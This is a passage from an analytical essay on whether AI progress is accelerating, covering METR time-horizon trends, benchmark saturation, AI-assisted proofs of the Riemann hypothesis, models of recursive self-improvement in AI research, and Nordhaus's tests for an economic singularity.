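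Fits over shorter periods also use fewer models. The horizon doubled about every 89 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August, then every 188 days between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Neither figure is much evidence of the trend, because a single strong or weak release can change the estimated doubling time by a factor of two.

The measured rate of improvement also depends on the choice of tasks. On the new tasks, METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper although the models had not changed. METR attributes these differences to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks. It did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on them, so the 2019 figure in the third column combines old and new measurements. Progress since 2024 looks faster than the long-run average on both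 sets of tasks, so the speed-up is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Tasks longer than a working day

By the spring of 2026, METR had too few long tasks to measure the best models' time horizons precisely. METR (2026) said in a February progress report that the tasks behind its original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. The enlarged set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, researchers need plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. When a model completes nearly every task, they have to extrapolate beyond the longest ones, and a few lucky or unlucky attempts can change the result a lot. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 already ranged from 170 to 729 minutes. If the human times for the longest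 tasks are wrong by a factor of two, the horizon can be wrong by about as much.

For these reasons METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group's running tracker, treats values above 16 hours as unreliable on that set of tasks. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart as "at least 16 hours". A lower bound can show that the time horizon is long, but it can't be used to calculate how fast the horizon is growing.

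*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update on 20 November, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The horizon grew from 320 minutes in November 2025 to 40 hours the following September, which roughly agrees with that rate. This is a little under three doublings in nine months, or one about every 97 days.

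Both figures are slightly longer than the 89 days that METR measured for 2024 and 2025. The comparison is loose because the tasks have changed, but the newest horizons don't suggest that the doubling time is still shrinking. Horizons appear to be growing exponentially at a very fast pace that began around 2024.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, keeps a separate series on hacking tasks. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it found that the newest models were ahead of its earlier trend. It also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's horizon at 80% success. The cyber series is useful because the institute doesn't sell AI models and chooses its own tasks. But a rise above the trend in the last few points could be a single jump or the start of a continuing acceleration, and only results from later models can show which.

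### Fitting a date to a few points

Some people go further and calculate when a curve will reach infinity. In Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), a half-joking exercise that includes a countdown clock, the author fitted a hyperbola to five series on AI. They were scores on a general-knowledge test called MMLU, computing output per dollar, the gaps between major model releases, the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour, and the share of code written by the assistant Copilot. The curve has the form

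value = k / (T − t) + c

where T is the date at which the value becomes infinite. For four of the five series, the fit kept improving as Pedersen moved T further into the future. A hyperbola whose T is very distant is almost a straight line, so those series contain no date at all. Only the count of papers had a best date, a Tuesday in 2034. Pedersen says plainly that this one series does all the work and that it measures researchers' excitement. When he corrected three wrong test scores, the date did not move, because the test scores had never affected it.

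The Copilot series had only two points, so for any future date, some hyperbola fits both exactly and reaches infinity on that date. Three points aren't much more reliable. Suppose a quantity measures 1, 2 and 4 in years 0, 1 and 2. Annual doubling and the formula 12 / (4 − t) − 2, where t is the year, both fit these numbers exactly, but doubling gives 16 in year 4, while the formula reaches infinity. If the last measurement had been 3.5, the fitted hyperbola would reach infinity in year 6, and if it had been 3, the fit would never reach infinity. Measurements of AI progress are seldom precise enough to distinguish these cases.

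Pedersen's data also do not support his conclusion that the machines are improving at a constant rate. Test scores that cannot exceed 100% have to flatten as they approach that limit. He also fitted the logarithm of computing output per dollar, so a straight line there means exponential growth.

### How quickly models exhaust hard tests

Two difficult benchmarks went from almost unsolved to almost solved within months. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, Epoch then declared the set exhausted. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar game-like environments that people can always solve. The best model scored 0.5% when the benchmark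 was released in March 2026, and on 3 September Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

The FrontierMath scores are not fully comparable, because Epoch published a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Where the answer key was wrong, correct answers were marked wrong, so early models may have been better than their scores indicated. Dropping seven problems would by itself have raised the launch score by less than one percentage point. Correcting the answers may have raised it more, though hardly enough to explain a rise to 97.6%.

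Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and manages what stays in its context. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, and this is the score to compare with those of earlier models. It scored 99.9% the same day on another harness, with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. The higher score is informative because users care about what the model can do with good software around it. But the extra 37 points came from the harness, so including them in the trend would add months of progress that the model itself didn't make.

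Even the comparable scores can give a false picture of acceleration.

| Best score on ARC-AGI-3 | Score | Share won ÷ share missed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 24 July 2026 | 30.2% | 0.43 |
| 3 September 2026 | 62.7% | 1.68 |

The score rose by about 7 percentage points a month up to July and about 24 a month afterwards. On the odds scale that underlies the ECI, it roughly tripled every month in both periods. The exact multiple is uncertain because the starting score was close to zero, but most of the apparent acceleration comes from the S-shaped curve that percentage scores follow as they rise from 0 to 100%.

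The same formula shows how test scores can rise suddenly while capability grows steadily. A score moves from 5% to 95% when a(C − D) rises by about 5.9. If the problems are all about equally hard, a is large, so a modest gain in capability is enough to produce that rise. Designers also tend to set a new test just beyond what existing models can do. Short benchmark lifespans show that models are improving quickly, but they are weak evidence that the pace is rising.

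### The mathematics results of 2026

The year's most surprising results were in mathematics. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a moving fluid always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that hours earlier Tristan Buckmaster had posted about progress he and Levent Alpöge had made on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI wrote its result in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Accounts of the result's scope differ. Business Today says OpenAI claimed that its unreleased system had helped solve part of the problem. It also cites The Guardian's figures of $15 million and 10,000 AI systems for the effort.

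The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is older and better known. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a formula estimates how many lie below any given number. The hypothesis implies a very tight limit on the error in that estimate. The exact conjecture is that all the relevant points where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero lie on a single line.

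In August Anthropic published a result related to the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude had found after being asked to work on the hypothesis itself. Scientific American judged at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and an internal version of Claude had proved it, along with a broader version, the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no conventional paper.

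Claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year, and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, remarks. This one survived. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared full confidence in it, and two organisations, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed their statement. Volunteers had checked four things:

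- The Lean version of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted beforehand, expresses what Riemann conjectured.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem at the end of the code is exactly that statement.
- Several separate proof checkers accept the argument.

The last check matters because Lean, like any software, can have bugs. The Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written Lean's small central checker, the kernel, in several languages, so a mistake in one version is unlikely to appear in the others.

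The evidence has become stronger since then. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files of the original passed his checks at the University of Waterloo and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. It passed Rubinstein's checks with six kernels the next day. The length of the first version is therefore a poor measure of how difficult the mathematics is. Alpöge had already admitted, in a post quoted by Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, that the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and that his figure of 250,000 pages for a written proof had been a joke.

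The Riemann Hypothesis still has no human-readable proof. Rubinstein's draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, runs to 265 pages and rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. In December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that no journal had published a complete readable account and that, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, nobody yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to pay its $1 million prize for the problem. Mathematicians can't yet say how original the ideas are or how much of them came from Claude, though none of this is a reason to doubt that the theorem is true. Alpöge says he guided the work to the right setting and Claude then "far outpaced" him.

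*We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) calls the three months between August's partial result and November's full proof "the real headline". That gap shows how wrong a judgement of what AI systems can prove may be a few months later. It doesn't measure a rate of improvement, because there is no scale on which one theorem counts as twice another, and the August result may not have been a step towards the November proof. The year's results show that the systems' mathematical ability is very high, but not whether it grew faster in the autumn than in the spring.

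### From checkable work to everything else

Fast progress is easier in mathematics, programming and hacking because a computer can test whether a proof is valid, a program runs or a break-in succeeded. Developers use these tests in reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever led a model to succeed. Because the tests are automatic, the model can make millions of attempts without a human judge. Automatic tests also let a trained model try many solutions and discard the ones that fail, so a model that is usually wrong can still produce a correct proof.

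Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes improving AI itself. This is plausible for some parts of AI research, such as making a training program run faster. It is less clear for choosing a research direction, where success may take months to recognise and people may disagree about whether it happened.

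METR's November update included some of these harder-to-check tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, and METR's researchers may be demanding judges of work in their own speciality. Still, the models can finish a week of well-defined work but could not design one useful evaluation, a larger gap than most people would expect from the headline time horizon.

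Data from ordinary work inside AI companies suggest a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compared estimates based on METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's measurements on their own staff's tasks. At 80% success, the chart-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the chart. That finding covers only four months at one company, and staff may give messier tasks to a better model, which would hold down its success rate. But if the difference in growth lasts, the fast doubling times apply to work with clear goals and automatic checks, and progress in everyday research is slower.

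Nobody has tracked AI performance over a long period on tasks that depend on judgement. METR's open-ended tasks are new, so they measure performance in 2026 but provide no earlier results for comparison. There is good evidence that AI progress has sped up since early 2024 on work that a computer can check, but not yet enough data to estimate the rate of progress on other work.

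## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Since 2024, AI systems have improved faster at tasks whose results a computer can check, but a boom in spending could explain that by itself. In a pre-singularity phase, the cause would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more. AI companies already use their own models in research. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, some observers expect this to lead to fully automated research and rapid acceleration, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

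A loop can exist without causing acceleration, and economists have a simple model of when it does cause it.

### When the loop accelerates

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure the level of AI software by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. Call this level A. If developers can reach the same standard with half the computing power, A has doubled. Progress also depends on R, the research effort that goes into better software. In a standard model from growth economics,

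growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here k is a constant, and λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If researchers partly duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate that the same effort can achieve. Kremer's equation for technology in general has the same form, with 1 − φ in place of β.

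While people do the research, R rises only if companies put more people and equipment into it. If AI did all of it, better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, so R would rise in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

Even with complete automation, the growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β. This matches the earlier condition that p must be above 1, since p equals 1 + λ − β. The model therefore doesn't support Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from such a loop.

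Suppose β is 1 and A first doubles in 12 months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). If λ is 1.2, this factor is about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. If λ is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before.

| Doubling of A | Months if λ = 1.2 | Months if λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 10.4 | 13.8 |
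| Third | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| Fourth | 7.9 | 18.2 |
| Fifth | 6.9 | 20.9 |
| Sixth | 6.0 | 24.0 |

If λ is 1.2, all the doublings together take 93 months, so A would reach infinity in less than eight years. If λ is 0.8, A never reaches infinity, but software still becomes 64 times as efficient in under nine years, so even a loop below the threshold can bring enormous progress. The two cases are hard to tell apart at first because they reach their second doubling less than four months apart, a gap that uneven model releases could easily hide.

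Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β without knowing either number. When software improves at a steady percentage rate, the growth in effort offsets the growing difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both A and R have tripled every year, which puts the ratio at the threshold of 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which would put the ratio above 1.

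Published estimates of the growth in A range widely, from 1.5 times a year for one stage of training in small models to 10 times a year for the whole process. If effort triples each year, these imply ratios of about 0.4 and 2.1. The historical record therefore can't show whether fully automated AI research would accelerate or gradually slow down.

### Experiments, chips and waiting

The simple model includes the number of researchers but not the equipment they need. To find out whether an idea works, AI researchers usually have to train a model with it, which takes up chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into the final training of models, and nearly all the rest went into experiments. If an AI system proposes ten times as many ideas, the number of chips available to test them does not grow tenfold as a result.

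Suppose that thinking and experiments matter equally, so that R is the square root of their product. If the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises R by only 41%. A λ of 1.2 then works like a λ of 0.6, and a loop that would have accelerated slows down instead. Better software might recover some of the loss by letting experiments run on fewer chips. It is unclear how far AI companies can replace experiments with thinking. Cunningham and colleagues discuss only one attempt to estimate this, and it was inconclusive.

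Even with unlimited chips, some steps in AI research would have to wait for others. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers it adds. The engineers must find, build and test improvements, and some of that work has to happen in sequence. Training runs also include calculations that depend on earlier ones. Automated researchers would also have to avoid repeating one another's work, which is difficult for copies of the same model with the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

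The outcome in Trammell's model depends on how quickly better technology raises the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. If this limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the simple model holds. If it rises more slowly, an explosion may take longer, or AI may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. He still thinks automated research would probably produce an explosion, but he says researchers have barely studied this limit.

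AI may also improve only some parts of its own software. If training a model consists of two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI reduces what one of them needs to almost nothing, training then takes about half as much computing power. Further work on that process saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making programs run faster on existing chips, and some of that work has a natural limit. A program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

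### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic has published the most figures on its own automation. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the company's claim that by May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code merged into its software, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Each engineer was also merging roughly eight times as many lines a day as in 2024.

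Writing code is only part of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems' success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to close to the test's ceiling fifteen months later. Researchers need this skill, but the test doesn't measure whether a model can choose a research question.

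In September the company published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the index uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, when more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None had reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that level would require an AI system to identify a problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

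IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages in July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how much of each task AI was doing, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level of AI involvement, so Anthropic was relying on its own product to rate that product. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees, which would let them check the ratings.

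The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how abruptly the work changed. AL4 is a threshold, so if many tasks were just below it in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have moved them all above it within months.

Clark (2026), however, recalls in *Import AI 458* that when he returned from paternity leave in late February, some colleagues no longer wrote code at all. They gave tasks to Claude, managed its work and checked the results. In one experiment, one person directed nine AI agents doing AI safety research. The index puts AI-led work that month at under 1%, so his account suggests either that the index counts such work strictly or that the people he noticed were a conspicuous minority.

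OpenAI's main claim is less precise. On 6 September it said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's agents had needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

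In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. OpenAI's willingness to give the agents so much more of its computing power is some evidence that their work is useful, but the figure doesn't measure how much faster the research became.

### Why a share is not a speed-up

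Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI eliminates 26 of them. The project now takes 74 days, so it runs 100/74, or 1.35, times as fast. The real gain from that part of the work would be smaller, because AI-led work still takes time and supervision. To double the pace this way, AI would have to eliminate half of the days. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into the limit it describes, The Next Web reports, because Claude now produces code faster than people can review it.

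The limit of 1.35 covers only the work that Claude leads, and it assumes that the index's percentages correspond to working time. Claude also saves time on tasks where it collaborates. It may also change what a company attempts, since staff can run tests that nobody had time to program before. The true speed-up could therefore be higher than 1.35, but nobody can calculate it from the share of work that Claude leads.

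Lines of code are a worse measure, as the padded first version of Claude's Riemann proof showed. An engineer who merges eight times as many lines may be doing eight times as much work or just accepting longer programs.

### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

A more direct criterion is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. To meet it, a company would have to consistently make as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, and the extra progress would have to come from AI doing the research rather than from more money, chips or staff. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained acceleration of this size.

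A month later, METR assessed Anthropic and found its capability scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. As quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it guessed that AI accounted for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration. Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would have made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. This is a large effect but less than a doubling, so the two findings are compatible.

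The 1.7 figure is only as reliable as METR's guess at the total speed-up, which ranges from 1.3 to 3 times. The same 80% share would put AI's part between about 1.2 and 2.6 times across that range. Ruling out training compute still leaves other explanations, such as more staff, better data or more chips for experiments.

The timing also complicates the claim that AI caused the acceleration. The faster trend began in October 2025, but Claude still led almost none of Anthropic's research in February 2026. AI could have caused the early part of the acceleration, but mainly by helping people who remained in charge of each task. The later rise to 26% can't explain how the acceleration began.

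Staff surveys give higher estimates but weaker evidence. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that it provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were poorly framed, and METR's previous research had shown that people struggle to judge such gains accurately. METR also criticised the risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

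Sceptics rely more on records of actual research tasks. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself but denies that this is about to accelerate out of control. According to Noahpinion's summary, Naam argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process, with no sign yet that progress is accelerating. Naam published this in September, before METR reported on Anthropic, so the claim about acceleration now needs qualifying. The claim that AI automates only short pieces of research still stands, and it agrees with OpenAI's own description of its system as an intern.

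Kirgis and colleagues tested whole projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two projects can't establish a success rate, and the researchers may have been strict judges because they had spent months on the same questions. Still, METR found the same pattern when it asked models to design new evaluations. The agents could carry out the work but could not turn it into research that experts in the subject would accept.

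Other evidence suggests that AI models' judgement is improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude and human researchers faced the same decisions about how to proceed with AI research. Claude models from 2025 did better than the people half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. These were individual decisions within a project, so a model could make most of them well and still pursue a question not worth asking.

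The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion also quotes, argues that the gap could close quickly. He compares AI research with mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. In both fields, he says, persistence can uncover many results that people have missed. The comparison fits work such as tuning a training program, where an agent can try thousands of variations. It is weaker where each trial means training a large model, because a failed training run uses much more computing power than a failed proof. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that automated tuning often reaches diminishing returns quickly, once the easy improvements have been made.

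### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A loop sustains acceleration if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human staff or computing power. Because AI does not yet do all the research, R does not rise in proportion to A, and the simple test of λ against β is no longer enough. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

strength of the loop = (λ/β) × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better software)

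The loop sustains itself if the result is above 1. They set the first quantity at 1. From Epoch's data they estimate the third at 6.5, which means that tripling A adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To keep the loop going, those seven points would have to triple research effort, which is a rise of about 15% per point.

To see whether AI comes close, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If the earlier model made researchers no faster and the later one made them four times as productive, each point raised productivity by about 9%. At that rate, tripling A would not quite double research effort. The loop would have a little more than half the strength it needs, even using a survey figure for productivity that is probably too high.

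A lower figure makes the loop much weaker. If the true gain over those 16 points was 1.4 times, the bottom of the range in METR's survey, each point was worth about 2%, and the loop would have to be about seven times as strong. Naam calculates that it would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger. Much of the difference between his estimate and that of Cunningham and colleagues could therefore come from how much one trusts researchers' reports of their own productivity.

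Two assumptions could reverse the answer. One is how fast software efficiency grows. If it grows 10-fold a year instead of threefold, λ/β is about 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the 9% estimate exceeds it. However, growth that fast should by itself have raised the ECI by about 15 points a year, roughly the whole rise that Epoch measured. Training compute has also been growing four- or fivefold a year, which should have added another nine or ten points. The threefold figure therefore fits the index better.

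The other assumption, that every point helps equally, is more doubtful. Early models hardly helped researchers. If the fourfold gain had all come from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those would have been worth about 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to be rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their average is evidence that the loop was too weak to sustain itself over the whole period, but it could miss a change in the most recent models.

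AI can also speed up its own development through hardware. More capable systems bring in more revenue, which buys more chips, and AI can help design and manufacture chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds these links to the model. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

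That result depends on fully automating software research, which Anthropic has not done in any category it measures. The six-year figure also comes from a simple simulation, and the six years start only once the automation is complete. Forethought assesses the loops separately, again assuming that AI can do the research. It estimates a probability of about 50% that better software alone would sustain acceleration, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. These estimates draw on mathematical work by two of the economists behind the simulation, so they don't independently support it.

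In September more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a joint paper on the pace of AI development. It includes tentative extrapolations in which AI could, by mid-2028, automate research projects that take months. The mix of authors matters because Hinton and Bengio do not work for the companies that stand to gain. But extending a trend in task length does not measure how much AI speeds up its own development. AI could learn to do such projects because companies kept buying chips, and whether progress then accelerated would depend on how much those projects improved the next model.

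If the loop does become strong enough, it may at first accelerate only some of AI's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad abilities that make AI useful in the rest of the economy. AI could get better at optimising software at an increasing rate, while its usefulness to a hospital or a building firm grew no faster than before.

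## Do the economic figures show a break from the past?

If AI were becoming more useful to hospitals and building firms at an increasing rate, the whole economy would eventually grow faster. The economist William Nordhaus worked out what signs would appear in economic statistics before that happened. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he described a boundary after which growth accelerates sharply because improvements in computing spread through the economy. A revised draft (2017) put that boundary at economic growth of 20% a year, and the final article was published in 2021. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

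### Can computing replace everything else?

Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. The rest of the economy grew far more slowly, because "the economy does not run on bits alone". People need food and houses, and firms need labour, energy and materials as well as information. Ever cheaper computing can transform the economy only if firms can use it in place of these other things.

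Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms increase their computing per worker when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. If the price of computing halves, a firm with an elasticity of 0.5 uses about 41% more computing per worker and spends less on computing than before. With an elasticity of 1.25, it uses about 138% more, and its spending on computing rises by 19%. As computing gets cheaper, its share of the firm's costs therefore grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

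In the table's example, the number of workers stays the same while the amount of computing grows. At the start, output is 1 and computing and labour are equally important.

| Amount of computing | Output if elasticity is 0.5 | Output if elasticity is 1 | Output if elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

In the first case, output can never more than double, because the workers become a bottleneck. Further progress in computing then adds almost nothing to the economy.

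Nordhaus's equation for growth shows why an elasticity above 1 leads to acceleration:

growth of output = α × (improvement in computers + growth in their number) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

In this model, α (alpha) is capital's share of national income, and capital means computers and software. If the elasticity is above 1, α rises towards 1, so the fast-growing part of the equation gets more and more weight. The economy also invests part of its output in building computers. Each new computer is better than the last, so the same investment produces more and more future output, and the growth rate keeps rising.

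In Nordhaus's simulation, the number of workers is constant, computers improve by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth is unremarkable for decades, then exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Capital ends up with nearly all the income, yet wages are growing by 200% a year by year 80 because labour receives a small share of an enormous total income. Output's doubling time keeps shrinking but, unlike in hyperbolic growth, output stays finite at every date.

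The acceleration in the simulation doesn't depend on AI doing any research. Computers improve at a constant rate throughout, and the acceleration comes entirely from using them in place of labour and building more of them. An economic singularity could therefore happen even if the loop of AI improving AI were too weak to sustain itself. AI could also improve at an increasing rate without causing an economic singularity, because of the bottleneck.

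Consumer spending could also create a bottleneck. When something gets much cheaper, people buy more of it but may still spend a smaller share of their income on it. Spending then shifts towards things that are slow to improve, such as haircuts and nursing, and overall growth slows. The economist William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s. Nordhaus found that, across 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929, those with fast-falling prices tended to lose a little of their share, which slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Six categories linked to information technology gained share as their prices fell, but the pattern within that group was inconsistent.

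### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus derived six tests from the model of production and applied them to American data, most of which ended in 2014 or 2015.

| If a singularity is approaching | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | It is close to 1, and the data can't show which side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was much lower after 1970 | Negative |
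| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year after 1990 and nearly 0.5 after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio of capital to output had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Its share rose, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Positive |
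| Statistics miss a rapid rise in productivity | Industries that use information technology showed no broad acceleration | Negative |

The last test addresses the claim, made by people in Silicon Valley, that official statistics miss the value of their products. Nordhaus agrees that the statistics undercount some improvements, such as those in mobile phones. But if computers were improving much more than the statistics show, the firms that use them would produce more with the same measured inputs. This extra output would appear as productivity growth in other industries, and he didn't find it.

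Even the two positive results are weak evidence. Housing and measurement problems explain some of the rise in capital's share, and Nordhaus says economists don't understand the rest well enough to connect it with computers. Computers and similar equipment had also recently become a smaller share of information capital.

To estimate how far away the singularity was, he extended the two positive trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share passes 80%. If the recent trend continued, capital would reach that share around 2100, give or take twenty years. The other trend gave a date more than a century away.

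These dates are the least convincing part of the paper. His model predicts a long slow phase and then a fast one, so extending a straight line from the slow phase will always put the singularity too late. He acknowledges that the elasticity may also change. Data from before 2015 measure how well firms could replace workers with the computers of that time. If an AI system can do most of an accountant's work, the elasticity may rise within a few years. The tests are good evidence that growth was not accelerating by 2014, but much weaker evidence about how soon acceleration could begin.

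### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) reports monthly on three of Nordhaus's tests and drops three. The lab finds the elasticity too hard to estimate regularly, and it has no up-to-date source for productivity that official statistics miss. It drops the ratio of capital to output because economists aren't sure which way it should move. The ratio could rise if firms build up a lot of capital before it produces much, but it would probably fall in a fully automated economy as each unit of capital produced more and more.

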